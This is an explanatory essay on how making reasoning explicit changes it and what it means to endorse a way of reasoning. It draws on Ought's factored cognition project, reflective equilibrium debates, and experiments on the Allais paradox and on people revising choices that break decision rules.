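# Endorsed reasoning and everyday reasoning: how making thought explicit changes how people think

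## Two things a record of reasoning can capture

A record of someone's reasoning can aim to show how they think from day to day, or a way of thinking they would endorse after examining it. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the small research group Ought, drew this distinction in a May 2018 talk about a project that recorded people working through hard questions. He said the project aimed to capture reasoning people would endorse, not an exact copy of how they reason in daily life. To make thinking explicit, Ought had to ask people to break it into small steps and work from limited information, and he assumed that these rules changed how they thought.

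Psychologists and decision analysts had run into the same difficulty decades earlier, when they asked people to talk while solving problems or to score options on separate criteria. They wanted to know how these procedures affect judgement. Ought asked the related question of what the record should capture if the procedures change the thinking anyway.

Ought was a non-profit with a mission to "leverage machine learning to help people think", according to *Ought — General Support* (2018), Open Philanthropy's explanation of its $525,000 grant. Stuhlmüller, who had come from a Stanford laboratory that studies computation and cognition, wanted records of reasoning because a machine-learning system needs examples to learn from. The board game Go has recorded human games as examples, as well as a clear task and objective, but deliberation has no obvious equivalent of any of these. The project's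 home page, *Factored Cognition*, describes the only concrete way Ought knew to get the data, which was to have people deliberate through explicit actions in narrow contexts and to record those actions. Factored cognition was Ought's term for dividing a complex piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, in this case done by different people. Software would then imitate what these people had done, so Ought cared a good deal whether they would endorse it.

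Ought (2023) has since announced that it had spun off Elicit, a company that builds research tools, and that most of its staff had moved there. It expected its own operations to be minimal for some years. Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, a short profile in his own words, identifies him as Elicit's chief executive. However, the distinction does not depend on the project or on machines.

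### A manager with two candidates

Everyday reasoning is the thinking people do when nobody asks to see it. Externalised reasoning is the thinking they do while putting their steps into words, notes or a diagram that others can inspect. Endorsed reasoning is a way of reasoning they would approve of after examining it.

A manager has to choose between two candidates, Harding and Webb. She has read both files and met both people, and by the time Webb leaves the room she wants Harding. She reached that preference through everyday reasoning, and she could not say much about what went into it.

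A colleague then asks her to go through the files again and say her thoughts aloud as they come, without explaining them. She hears herself mention for the third time how easy Harding was to talk to, and it bothers her a little. She still wants Harding, but less firmly.

Next the colleague hands her a sheet with five criteria. She scores each candidate from 1 to 5 on each criterion and adds up the scores.

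| Criterion | Harding | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | 3 | 4 |
| Relevant experience | 3 | 4 |
| Reliability, from references | 3 | 4 |
| Writing | 3 | 5 |
| Ease with clients | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 19 |

Webb wins. Finally she looks back over all of this and asks which method she would want to use for the next vacancy. She might pick the sheet. She might decide that the sheet is silly, because the job is mostly dealing with clients and the sheet gives ease with clients no more weight than writing. If she counts ease with clients twice, Harding wins by 22 to 21. Or she might trust her first impression. Any of these could be her endorsed reasoning, and the record of the earlier steps isn't enough to tell which.

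Her everyday and externalised reasoning differed here when talking made her notice something she would otherwise have passed over. Her externalised and endorsed reasoning would differ if she filled in the sheet as her colleague asks and then rejected its weights. Her everyday and endorsed reasoning would differ if she hired on impression all year and, when someone raised it, said she wished she didn't. But a manager who has always thought in scores, and approves of doing so, reasons in much the same way whether she is alone, filling in a form or defending her methods.

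The word "would" in the definition also matters, because people can endorse a procedure they have never carried out. In that case, there is no everyday reasoning of theirs to capture, and the only way to record endorsed reasoning is to have them do something new.

Writing down one's reasoning can also affect a real decision. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, retell the case of a decision maker who had already settled on an action. He worked through his values and beliefs systematically only because he needed a document to justify it, but doing so shifted his opinion. They present this as an anecdote and acknowledge that both sides of the debate have plenty of them.

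### Descriptive, normative, prescriptive

An older distinction in the study of judgement and decision making sorts claims about thinking into descriptive, normative and prescriptive models. A descriptive model explains how people judge and decide, a normative model is a standard for evaluating what they do, and a prescriptive model is a design for improvement, which Baron (2012) compares to engineering. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, he traces the distinction to the 1980s, when three publications, including one by Bell and colleagues, arrived at it independently.

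Bell and colleagues separate the three by how one would test them. A descriptive account of the manager is good if it predicts what she chooses. A normative account has to offer an acceptable ideal of choice. That ideal includes getting the right answer, here the candidate who would do better in the job, and being coherent. If she puts the chance that Harding is the better hire at 0.6 and the chance that Webb is at 0.7, she is incoherent, because the two add up to more than 1. A prescriptive proposal such as the score sheet is good if it helps people like her decide better.

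The same behaviour therefore matters in different ways. Suppose she turns down a candidate in favour of a rival who is worse in some respects and better in none. A theory of ideal choice should not permit this, a theory of how managers actually choose has to explain it, and whoever designs the hiring forms has to find a way to prevent it.

Everyday reasoning is plainly the subject matter of descriptive work. Endorsed reasoning should not be classed as normative, even though "what I would stand behind" sounds a lot like "how I ought to think". Baron argues that normative standards need a justification that is independent of observations of people's judgements. If researchers assumed that people are rational and derived the standards from what people do, they would conclude that people are rational and that nobody needs help. Deriving the standards from what people approve of would be circular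 in the same way. Whatever rule the manager approved of would be the right rule, so she could never endorse a bad one.

People can think well of a bad method. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, studied free-form interviews like the one that gave the manager her first impression. According to Scientific American, people predicted college students' grades for a semester less accurately when they interviewed the students in addition to seeing their grade averages. In a further study, Dana and colleagues found that participants believed in interviews so firmly that they preferred a random interview, which was invalid by design, to no interview. Grades are not job performance, and believing that a method helps is weaker than endorsing it after seeing its results. Some of those participants might have dropped the interview once they saw what it did to their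 accuracy. Even so, the findings show a gap between approval and accuracy in a setting similar to the manager's.

Endorsed reasoning is not the same as the prescriptive either. A design can help people who have never examined it. In Baron's example, an employer knows that people tend to keep whatever the default is, so he makes a diversified portfolio the default retirement plan. The employees end up with a sensible plan even if they never approved of any rule for choosing one. People can also endorse reasoning that doesn't help them. The manager might stand behind an elaborate calculation of expected benefits for every vacancy, but the time it takes might outweigh the benefit of a better choice. Baron makes the general point that a person who tries to apply a normative model in full can do worse than a person with a decent rule of thumb.

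The remaining term, "descriptive", applies to endorsement in one sense, because whether the manager endorses the score sheet is a fact about her that a psychologist could find out. But this fact is about her attitude towards a method, and it does not show how she ordinarily picks between two people.

Endorsing one's reasoning is not enough to make it rational on either side of a long dispute about normative standards, which Elqayam and Over (2016) set out in *From Is to Ought*. Some researchers measure rationality by conformity to a standard such as logic or probability theory. Others measure it by whether people achieve their own goals, and would have psychologists drop normative concerns altogether. Endorsement falls short even on the goal-based view, where it might seem closer to what matters because the goals belong to the person doing the endorsing. The manager's goal, for example, is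 to make a good hire, and she doesn't achieve it just by standing behind her impressions.

### Change, accuracy and endorsement

People who argue about the value of spelling out one's reasoning often treat three questions as one: whether doing so changes the thinking, whether it makes the answer more accurate, and whether the person endorses the result.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, define reactivity and veridicality. A spoken report is reactive if speaking changes the thinking it reports. Speaking may change how the person thinks through a problem, and perhaps her answer, or it may only slow her down. Veridicality is how accurately the report describes the thinking that took place. A report can leave out thoughts or include thoughts that never occurred, and Russo and colleagues regard the second error as usually more serious.

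A report can capture one of these well and the other badly. If the manager thinks aloud, she may report only thoughts she really had, but the report may still be a poor guide to how she decides alone, because alone she would not have noticed how often she came back to Harding's charm. If she decides in silence and explains herself afterwards, speaking cannot disturb the decision, but she has to rely on memory. Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or fabrication in after-the-fact reports on all four of the tasks they tried.

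Their results also show that a change in thinking can help or hurt performance. Compared with working in silence, thinking aloud raised students' accuracy by 20 percentage points when they picked the better of two simple gambles, but lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It had no reliable effect on accuracy in the other two tasks, anagrams and visual puzzles. So even if we know that talking altered the manager's thinking, we can't tell from that alone whether she is now more likely to hire the right person. An unchanged score wouldn't prove that her thinking had stayed the same, either. Russo and colleagues used accuracy and response time because there is no perfect measure of the underlying process, and they acknowledge that the process could change without affecting either.

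Scoring five criteria is a different intervention from thinking aloud. It is an example of decomposition, which means splitting a question into parts, answering each part and combining the answers by a rule. The alternative is holistic judgement, in which a person answers the question as a whole. The manager could decompose the question silently, or think aloud while judging holistically, so evidence about decomposition does not automatically apply to thinking aloud, or vice versa. Ought's method combined externalising with decomposition. Bell and colleagues list whether people left to themselves break problems up or think more intuitively as a question for descriptive research. They suggest that some people would be wise to carry on as usual, because a new mode of analysis might get in the way of their creative thinking.

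Filling in a score sheet is meant to be the thinking itself, not a report of thinking done elsewhere, so the question of veridicality is whether the decision actually came from the scoring. The manager already wants Harding when she starts, and Bell and colleagues warn that a preference for an action can influence assessments that the method needs to keep separate. If she marks Webb down by one point on three of the criteria, Harding wins by 17 to 16. The sheet then looks like a decomposition, but its scores reflect a holistic judgement she had already made.

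Asking people what they endorse can itself produce the endorsement. Bell and colleagues imagine a Mr Johnson who cannot decide between options A and C because they differ in too many ways. An analyst invents an option B, such that Johnson comfortably prefers A to B and B to C. Johnson also thinks his preferences should be transitive, meaning that if he prefers A to B and B to C, he should prefer A to C. He concludes that deep down he prefers A. Although he accepted every step, Bell and colleagues say the analyst may have led him there with "magic mirrors". They suggest checking this by looking for an option D such that he prefers C to D and D to A. If the analyst can find one, Johnson will have accepted every step of two arguments with opposite conclusions. The manager's colleague could do the same to her with an imaginary third candidate, and she might sincerely report that she endorsed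 whichever result he had steered her to.

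## What it means to endorse a way of reasoning

Mr Johnson's analyst used an invented option to lead him to prefer A to C. Mr Johnson endorsed a general rule about preferences, two comparisons and a conclusion, but nobody asked him whether he endorsed the procedure as a whole. He might well have refused, since few people would want to settle their choices with options that somebody else made up to get a result.

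A person can endorse a conclusion, a single step, a general rule or a whole procedure, and endorsing one doesn't commit her to the others. Schoolchildren sometimes reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. A teacher will endorse the answer, which happens to be right, but reject the step. Zeno argued that Achilles can never catch a tortoise that has a head start, because each time he reaches the point where the tortoise was, it has moved on. Many people accept every step of this argument but reject the conclusion. They infer that the argument contains a mistake, even if they can't find it.

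A reader can also come to doubt a conclusion when no particular step looks wrong. Suppose an argument needs 20 independent steps to hold and she is 95% sure of each. She should be only about 36% sure that they all hold (0.95 to the 20th power), so she can endorse each step and still reasonably decline to bet on the conclusion. Similarly, a juror may endorse the rule that the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and vote to acquit, while thinking that the defendant probably did it.

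It also matters when a person approves of a way of reasoning, and what came before her approval. Suppose a gambler has thrown a fair die 19 times without a six. The chance of a six on the next throw is still one in six, but he thinks a six is due. His mistake is tempting because it resembles the true claim that, before he started, he had about a 97% chance of at least one six in 20 throws. That figure no longer applies after 19 throws without a six.

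The gambler might approve of his reasoning immediately, at the table. He might approve after thinking it over alone, or only until he hears a good objection. Another question is what he would approve of if he had full information, though this condition is never met in practice. The answers could all differ. Endorsed reasoning has to survive some examination, so immediate approval is not enough. Much of the philosophical disagreement about endorsement is about how much examination is required.

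### Bringing rules and cases into agreement

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book from the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an influential account of how rules of reasoning come to be justified. He took his problem from David Hume, who asked what justifies our expectations about the future. Bread has nourished people so far and they expect it to nourish them tomorrow, but they could suppose without contradiction that it will poison them. Goodman thought nobody could have a guarantee that such an expectation is right, because good arguments about the future sometimes turn out to have false conclusions.

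*Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (Stich and Nisbett, 1980) describes Goodman's account of how reasoning is justified. Goodman held that a rule of deduction is justified by its agreement with the particular deductions people make and accept, and that a particular deduction is justified by following the rules. He admitted that this looks circular but thought the circle a good one. People change a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. He wrote of rules and inferences that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either". He then gave the same account of how predictions are justified.

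The adjustment can change either the rule or the inference. Someone who believes that whatever has always happened will keep happening has to conclude that he will live for ever, since he has woken up every morning so far. He won't accept that, so he changes the rule. If a manager notices that her last three good hires all had their interviews on a Friday, she may start to favour Friday candidates. But if she also firmly believes that three cases prove very little, she will drop the inference about Fridays. Goodman didn't say what she should do if she is unwilling to give up either one. Stich and Nisbett interpret him as accepting any of a wide range of resolutions.

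John Rawls applied the idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the result reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements have come to fit one another. He was more selective about the starting judgements, admitting only "considered" ones, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose by the answer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). The gambler's hunch at the table fails the last condition because he has money on the six, though he could still hold the same view calmly the next morning.

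Rawls also separated a narrow equilibrium from a wide one. In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that match his initial judgements, apart from a few irregularities that he smooths out. To reach a wide equilibrium, he has to consider all the principles that his judgements might plausibly fit, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant theory from psychology, economics or other fields. He may give up any of his initial judgements in the process. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this task, and treated wide equilibrium as an ideal that people can approach by comparing their view with a few serious rivals.

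It is also hard to know when someone has reached reflective equilibrium. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, observe that philosophers constantly discuss the method but have rarely tried to state it formally. Rawls accepted that even one person might be able to reach more than one equilibrium, and that the course of their reflection might affect which one they reached.

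The moral philosopher Richard Brandt saw no reason to think that people's confidence in their initial judgements is a sign that those judgements deserve belief. If they don't, a person could reach a set of views that are consistent but false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual defence, that this objection applies mainly to the narrow version, where reflection changes little. In the wide version, a belief still holds after being tested against everything else the person thinks, which surely gives some reason to accept it.

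### The gambler who approves of his rule

Stich and Nisbett turned a worry like Brandt's into a counterexample involving real people. It concerns the rule that, in a fair game of chance, an outcome is more likely after n + 1 misses in a row than after n.

1. On Goodman's account, a rule is justified if it agrees with the inferences people make and, on reflection, accept.
2. Many gamblers regularly infer in line with the rule about misses.
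3. If someone stated the rule to them, they would accept it.
4. The rule is therefore in reflective equilibrium for these gamblers, and Goodman has to call it justified for them.
5. The rule is plainly not justified.

It follows that reflective equilibrium isn't sufficient for justification. Stich and Nisbett argue that it isn't necessary either, because people also reject good rules. For example, if both parents are taller than about 95% of their sex, their children will on average be less exceptionally tall. Most people expect the children to be just as tall for their sex as the parents are, and the rules they give when questioned are inconsistent with the correct answer.

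The second premise is hard to dispute. The third is weaker, and they admit that the evidence for it is less substantial than the evidence that people reason badly. Their best evidence is a logic textbook. In the 1874 edition of his *Elements of Logic*, Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, wrote, presumably after some thought, that if a face of a die has failed to appear in very many throws, its chances of appearing grow until they are close to certainty. They also cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment from a table of results. Of 664 treated patients, 581 recovered, and of 328 untreated patients, 287 did. Both rates are 87.5%, so the table is no evidence that the treatment works. Many participants nevertheless concluded that it did because most of the treated patients got better, and they were prepared to defend the rule behind that inference. Later experiments showed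 people how they had reasoned and then asked them more directly what they endorse.

A defender of Goodman could reply that the gambler's equilibrium is unstable. Stich and Nisbett agree that people can often learn better. They would ask a believer in the rule whether past throws of the dice have any causal effect on future ones. When he said no, they would ask how a long run of misses could then raise the chance of a hit. He would usually have no answer and be ready to hear that the throws are independent. On this reply, a rule counts only if it would survive careful comparison with the person's other rules and beliefs, which moves from narrow equilibrium towards wide.

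Their answer is that people can be taught to accept the fallacy as well as to reject it. They got a few people who rejected it to waver by arguing that a fair coin must come up heads about half the time in the long run, so a run of heads has to be followed by extra tails. They stopped before converting anyone, for what they call obvious moral reasons, but they saw little reason to doubt that a professor could persuade an untrained undergraduate. If so, what a person endorses after reflection depends on who guides him.

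This point is more convincing about real people than about wide equilibrium. The argument for extra tails contains an error. If ten heads come first and the next 1,000 flips split evenly, the total is 510 heads in 1,010 flips, or 50.5%. The share of heads ends up close to half without any extra tails, because the first ten flips are such a small part of the total. The question about causes contains no such error. A gambler who heard both arguments and the reply to each would probably give up his rule for good. But most gamblers will hear one argument from one person, so the worry still applies to them.

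The other defence is to insist that the rule is justified for the gambler, though not for the rest of us, because he has no higher standard than his own reflection. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre and say that nearly every philosopher would agree with them. Their reply appeals to how a certain group of people uses the word "justified". Stich later attacked such appeals too, and argued in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* that his most serious objection to reflective equilibrium counted against a whole tradition in the theory of knowledge. The review of his *Collected Papers, Volume 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the difficulty as one of deciding whose concept of justification to use, and lists analytic philosophers, Westerners in general, East Asians and the Yanomami among the candidates.

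### Asking the experts

In 1980, though, Stich and Nisbett thought the reflective equilibrium of people who know more took precedence over a person's own. On this version, a rule is justified if it captures the reflective practice of the experts that a society recognises. The gambler's rule is therefore unjustified, because experts on probability reject it. This version also fits how educated people behave, since they defer to authorities on air crashes, the authenticity of paintings and the validity of theorems, and are generally right to do so.

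They then gave this version up because it couldn't account for a rebel who says that he has thought carefully about a rule, knows that the experts reject it, and believes that it is justified and the experts are wrong. He may be foolish, but he isn't contradicting himself, as he would be if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts". So they settled on a looser analysis, in which calling a rule justified means that it accords with the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. Most speakers mean the recognised experts, and the rebel means himself. They accepted that, on this analysis, some disputes about justification have no rational resolution and end, like political disputes, through power, style and accident.

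Feldman (1983), in *Stich and Nisbett on Justifying Inference Rules*, replies that this proposal faces much the same objections as the accounts it was meant to replace. The gambler could be one such objection. If he thinks that the appropriate people are other gamblers, he speaks truly when he calls his rule justified, so the counterexample to Goodman's account applies here too. Coppée is also a problem for the version that appeals to experts. He was a professor who had published a logic textbook, and a reader looking for an authority on inference in 1874 might easily have found him.

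A further problem arises if we ask what the gambler himself endorses, which is not quite the original question. Statisticians' approval bears on this only if he is willing to defer to them, and then he endorses the procedure of asking a statistician more than any rule about dice. He could endorse that procedure sincerely and still feel, every time he picks up the dice, that a six is due.

### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoners

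In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments could not show ordinary people to be fundamentally irrational, because the standards for judging their reasoning come from their own intuitions.

Stich's critical paper *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) quotes Cohen's argument at length. Cohen defines an intuition as an immediate and untutored inclination to judge that something is so, for instance that one statement follows from another. On his account, a theory of how people ought to reason is the simplest set of principles that captures most of these intuitions. It can leave scattered exceptions unexplained, much as the ideal gas laws do. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to judge good and bad reasoning, which Cohen calls their competence, would look for the simplest principles that capture most of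 the same intuitions, and so would arrive at the same theory. Cohen concludes that the account of how people ought to reason can't diverge from the account of their competence. If the two seemed to diverge, the new evidence about competence would be a reason to revise the standards.

Cohen accepted that people make mistakes, but he classed them as errors of performance, following Noam Chomsky's linguistics. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence and says something ungrammatical still knows the grammar of her language. Likewise, reasoning badly when distracted or when there is too much to remember doesn't show that a person's competence is faulty. This comparison links his argument to narrow equilibrium, which *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a philosophical paper on Rawls's distinction, also likens to writing a grammar that describes what a speaker can do.

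The gambler is a harder case for Cohen than a slip of the tongue, because the gambler's immediate and untutored inclination is that a six is due. To call this an error of performance, Cohen would have to say that the gambler also has opposing intuitions, such as that past rolls don't affect the next one, and that the simplest theory of all his intuitions favours those. People readily give way when asked about causes, which suggests that this is often true, but it would have to be checked for each person.

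Stich objects that Cohen assumes everybody has the same competence. Speakers of French and Korean have different linguistic competences, and an Oxford don and a crofter in Shetland also differ, though less dramatically. This isn't a problem for linguists, because they don't ask which language is correct. Theorists of good reasoning do have to ask which way of reasoning is correct, and if people differ in their basic competence, Cohen's method yields several sets of standards and no way to choose among them. Treating each person's competence as right for that person would make a stupid inference acceptable as long as it came naturally to the person making it. Using the majority's competence as the standard won't work if there is no majority, and if most people overlook the way extremes tend to be followed by something more ordinary (as with the tall parents), then the majority reasons badly.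 Stich then returns to experts, since sensible people do come to distrust their first intuitions when they learn that specialists reason otherwise.

Stich's claim that people differ in competence is less secure than his other claims. He says that many of the facts are not yet known, and much of his evidence consists of errors in experiments, which Cohen would attribute to performance rather than competence. But Cohen's argument requires everyone to have the same competence, and according to Stich, Cohen supports this only by briefly suggesting that competence may be innate.

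Elqayam and Evans (2011) make a different criticism in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*. They argue that researchers must keep theories of competence separate from standards of good reasoning, because equating the two means inferring what people ought to do from what they do. Even if all humans shared one competence, researchers would still have to show that it was a good one. Baron similarly objects to deriving standards from the behaviour they are supposed to assess. Stein, in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, examines the general argument that norms and abilities share a source in intuition, and the version that names reflective equilibrium as that source. Stein finds both appealing at first but concludes that neither establishes that humans are rational.

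### Embarrassment and the better-informed self

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that a way of behaving is irrational for a person if she is embarrassed by it once somebody has analysed it for her. The analyst gives her no new facts about the world and only shows her what she did, for instance that she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Two people can behave identically and get different verdicts if only one of them is embarrassed. This test requires neither a full set of principles nor a panel of experts, and it helps distinguish mistakes people would correct if they understood them from habits they would keep.

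The embarrassment test checks for endorsement at a definite point, after one clear analysis, and it can be carried out on real people. It also asks for less than reflective equilibrium does, because a person who isn't embarrassed may still hold views that don't fit together. But embarrassment depends on understanding. A gambler who can't follow the point about independent throws won't be embarrassed, so his behaviour passes the test, while the same behaviour fails if a quicker gambler sees the point. It seems wrong that being slower to understand an objection could make a person more rational.

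Ideal-adviser accounts remove that problem by replacing the person with an improved version of him. Philosophers developed them mainly to say what is good for someone. In the 1980s, Peter Railton suggested that a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. The adviser says what the person should do in his actual position, which may differ from what the adviser himself would do. In the gambler's case, the relevant rule is the one a better-informed version of him would want him to use. That adviser might calculate probabilities himself but want the gambler to follow a cruder rule, such as never raising a bet on the grounds that a number is overdue.

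It is hard to specify what the adviser should know. If he knows everything, he knows how the next throw will land, and he will recommend whatever rule happens to pick the winner, even the gambler's. So he must not know how future throws will land. But if he knows the physics of dice and the record of every past throw, and still reasons as the gambler does, he may read the record as excellent evidence about which numbers are due. More facts won't correct a bad rule for using facts. Railton's condition that the adviser makes no errors of reasoning does correct it, but someone then has to define what counts as an error, and in doing so they decide whether the gambler's rule is acceptable before anyone asks what the gambler would endorse.

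Goodman, Cohen, and Stich and Nisbett were writing about justified or correct reasoning, Gilboa about rationality, and Railton about a person's good. The table adapts their accounts to a single question, whether the gambler's rule counts as endorsed. It assumes that the gambler follows the rule, accepts it when someone states it to him, and has not yet heard an objection.

| Account | What the rule has to pass | Does the gambler's rule count as endorsed? |
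|---|---|---|
| Goodman | Agreement with the inferences he makes and accepts | Yes |
| Rawls, narrow equilibrium | Fit with his considered judgements, after small corrections | Yes, if he still believes it when he is calm and has no money at stake |
| Rawls, wide equilibrium | Comparison with rival rules and all the relevant arguments | Probably not, although a gambler who hears only some of the arguments might keep it |
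| Expert equilibrium, which Stich and Nisbett considered and dropped | Agreement with the reflective practice of recognised experts | No, whatever he thinks of it himself |
| Stich and Nisbett, final version | Agreement with the practice of the people the speaker thinks appropriate | No if the speaker has statisticians in mind, yes if he has gamblers in mind |
| Cohen | A place in the simplest theory of people's intuitions | No, if his other intuitions outweigh the feeling that a six is due |
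| Gilboa | No embarrassment after an analysis of what he did | Yes if he shrugs, no if he winces |
| Ideal adviser | Approval by a better-informed version of him | No, provided that the adviser already reasons correctly about chance |

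## What people endorse when shown how they reasoned

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to make two hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers violated a principle of his own theory of rational choice. Savage thought it over, reversed one of his preferences and later wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais believed the original answers were reasonable.

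Researchers have since repeated this exchange with many other people. They show someone a rule that her own choices broke and ask what she wants to do about it. She can change her choices to fit the rule or keep them and give up the rule, but many people do neither.

### The Allais choices

In the usual dollar version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, each paying nothing otherwise. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

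To see what is odd about this, suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each gamble.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

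Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so they are no reason to prefer either option. That leaves the first 11 tickets, which are identical across the two choices. In *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, Weber describes the second choice as the first with a common consequence removed, the 89% chance of $1 million.

Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers lottery P to lottery Q should also prefer a mixture of P and any third lottery to the same mixture of Q and that third lottery. Here P is $1 million for certain, and Q is a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Each safer option gives her an 11% chance of P, and each riskier option gives her an 11% chance of Q instead. She should therefore choose the safer option both times if she prefers P, and the riskier option both times if she prefers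 Q.

The two choices also conflict under expected utility, the theory that people should weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Let u(1) and u(5) be the values she puts on $1 million and $5 million, and let winning nothing have a value of 0. Taking the certain million means that u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). Taking the riskier option in the second choice means that 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), so no values of u(1) and u(5) are consistent with both choices.

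Someone who gives the popular answers can still defend them. If she gambles in the first choice and wins nothing, she will know she gave up a certain million. In the second choice she would probably have won nothing anyway, so losing would hurt less. This defence is weaker when the choices are shown as tickets, because someone who takes the riskier option and draws ticket 1 misses a million dollars in both cases. People's answers might therefore depend on how an experimenter displays the choices.

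### Showing people the arguments

Kenneth MacCrimmon did the pioneering work in 1968. He discussed several rules of decision theory with his participants in free-form conversation, according to Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite his experiment among early evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct choices that break it. They also list weaknesses of this early work, including small samples, little or no payment for careful choices, and experimenters who guided the reconsideration. Participants may well agree with an expert on decision theory out of politeness.

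In "Who accepts Savage's axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 participants make hypothetical Allais-type choices and then read an argument against their choices. Those who had broken the axiom read Savage's case for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When they chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated this test with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 participants broke the axiom. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of those 60 switched to choices that fitted the axiom. But 31 of the 87 who had kept to the axiom switched to the Allais pattern after reading the argument for that pattern. In the end, 61 people broke the axiom, one more than at the start.

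The violations also became more alike. Before reading the arguments, people broke the axiom in both possible directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 showed the reverse, for which nobody had given them a reason. The arguments made people think again and seem to have removed many violations that had no good defence, but people still disagreed about the Allais pattern itself. Stich and Nisbett had worried that what a person endorses depends on who guides his reflection, and here a short written argument moved about a third of the people who had kept to the axiom away from it.

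### Picking the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) wanted to confront people with a conflict between two of their own decisions, without an expert's argument. So they had 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, decide which rules they wanted before choosing between any lotteries.

Each rule appeared as a diagram of coloured circles, each standing for an unspecified lottery with prizes of up to $30. Participants could let the rule choose for them or make the choice themselves. For instance, someone who had picked A over B and B over C could let transitivity pick A over C. This decision might determine their pay, so they had a reason not to accept a rule they disliked. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them taken from experiments in which people had often broken the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a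 rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

On average, about 85% of participants selected each rule. To check whether people were agreeing to whatever they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Only about 10% selected these.

The table shows what people did when their choices broke a rule they had selected, with the number of conflicts in brackets. The rows do not quite add up to 100% because in a few cases people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices without removing the conflict.

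| Rule | What it requires | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (52) | Pick A over B every time if you pick it once | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives (63) | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity (41) | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (22) | Keep your preference when a part that both lotteries share changes | 55% | 0% | 41% |
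| Independence (96) | Keep your preference when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance (194) | Pick the lottery that gives better chances of winning more than any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six (468) | | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck emphasise that when people resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule, they sided with the rule 79% of the time. But people left many conflicts unresolved. Across all conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule slightly less than half the time.

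People readily corrected themselves on consistency, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, but were much less willing to do so on independence. The Allais pattern also breaks branch independence, because the second pair of options changes the outcome of the 89% branch that both options share. Nobody who broke branch independence gave up the rule, which seems to support Savage, but there were only 22 such cases.

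A follow-up with 500 people online makes the result for independence look even weaker. When participants selected the independence axiom and then broke it, they changed their choices in 31% of cases and dropped the axiom in 24%. When they selected its opposite and then broke that, the figures were 31% and 22%. If people are equally willing to adjust their choices to fit a rule and its opposite, the adjustments are weak evidence that they find the rule convincing.

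### Reconsidering a retirement plan

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports the largest shift towards the standard rules. The researchers asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investment choices. The students answered some questions in several forms that the theory treats as equivalent. For example, a 50% chance of entering a second draw with a 50% chance of a prize is the same as a 25% chance of the prize. If a student chose differently in two equivalent questions, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently. She could then change either answer, both or neither.

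To make the independence axiom easier to grasp, Benjamin and colleagues broke it into six simpler rules. They brought 237 students back for a second session two to four weeks later. Among these students, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session, and violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

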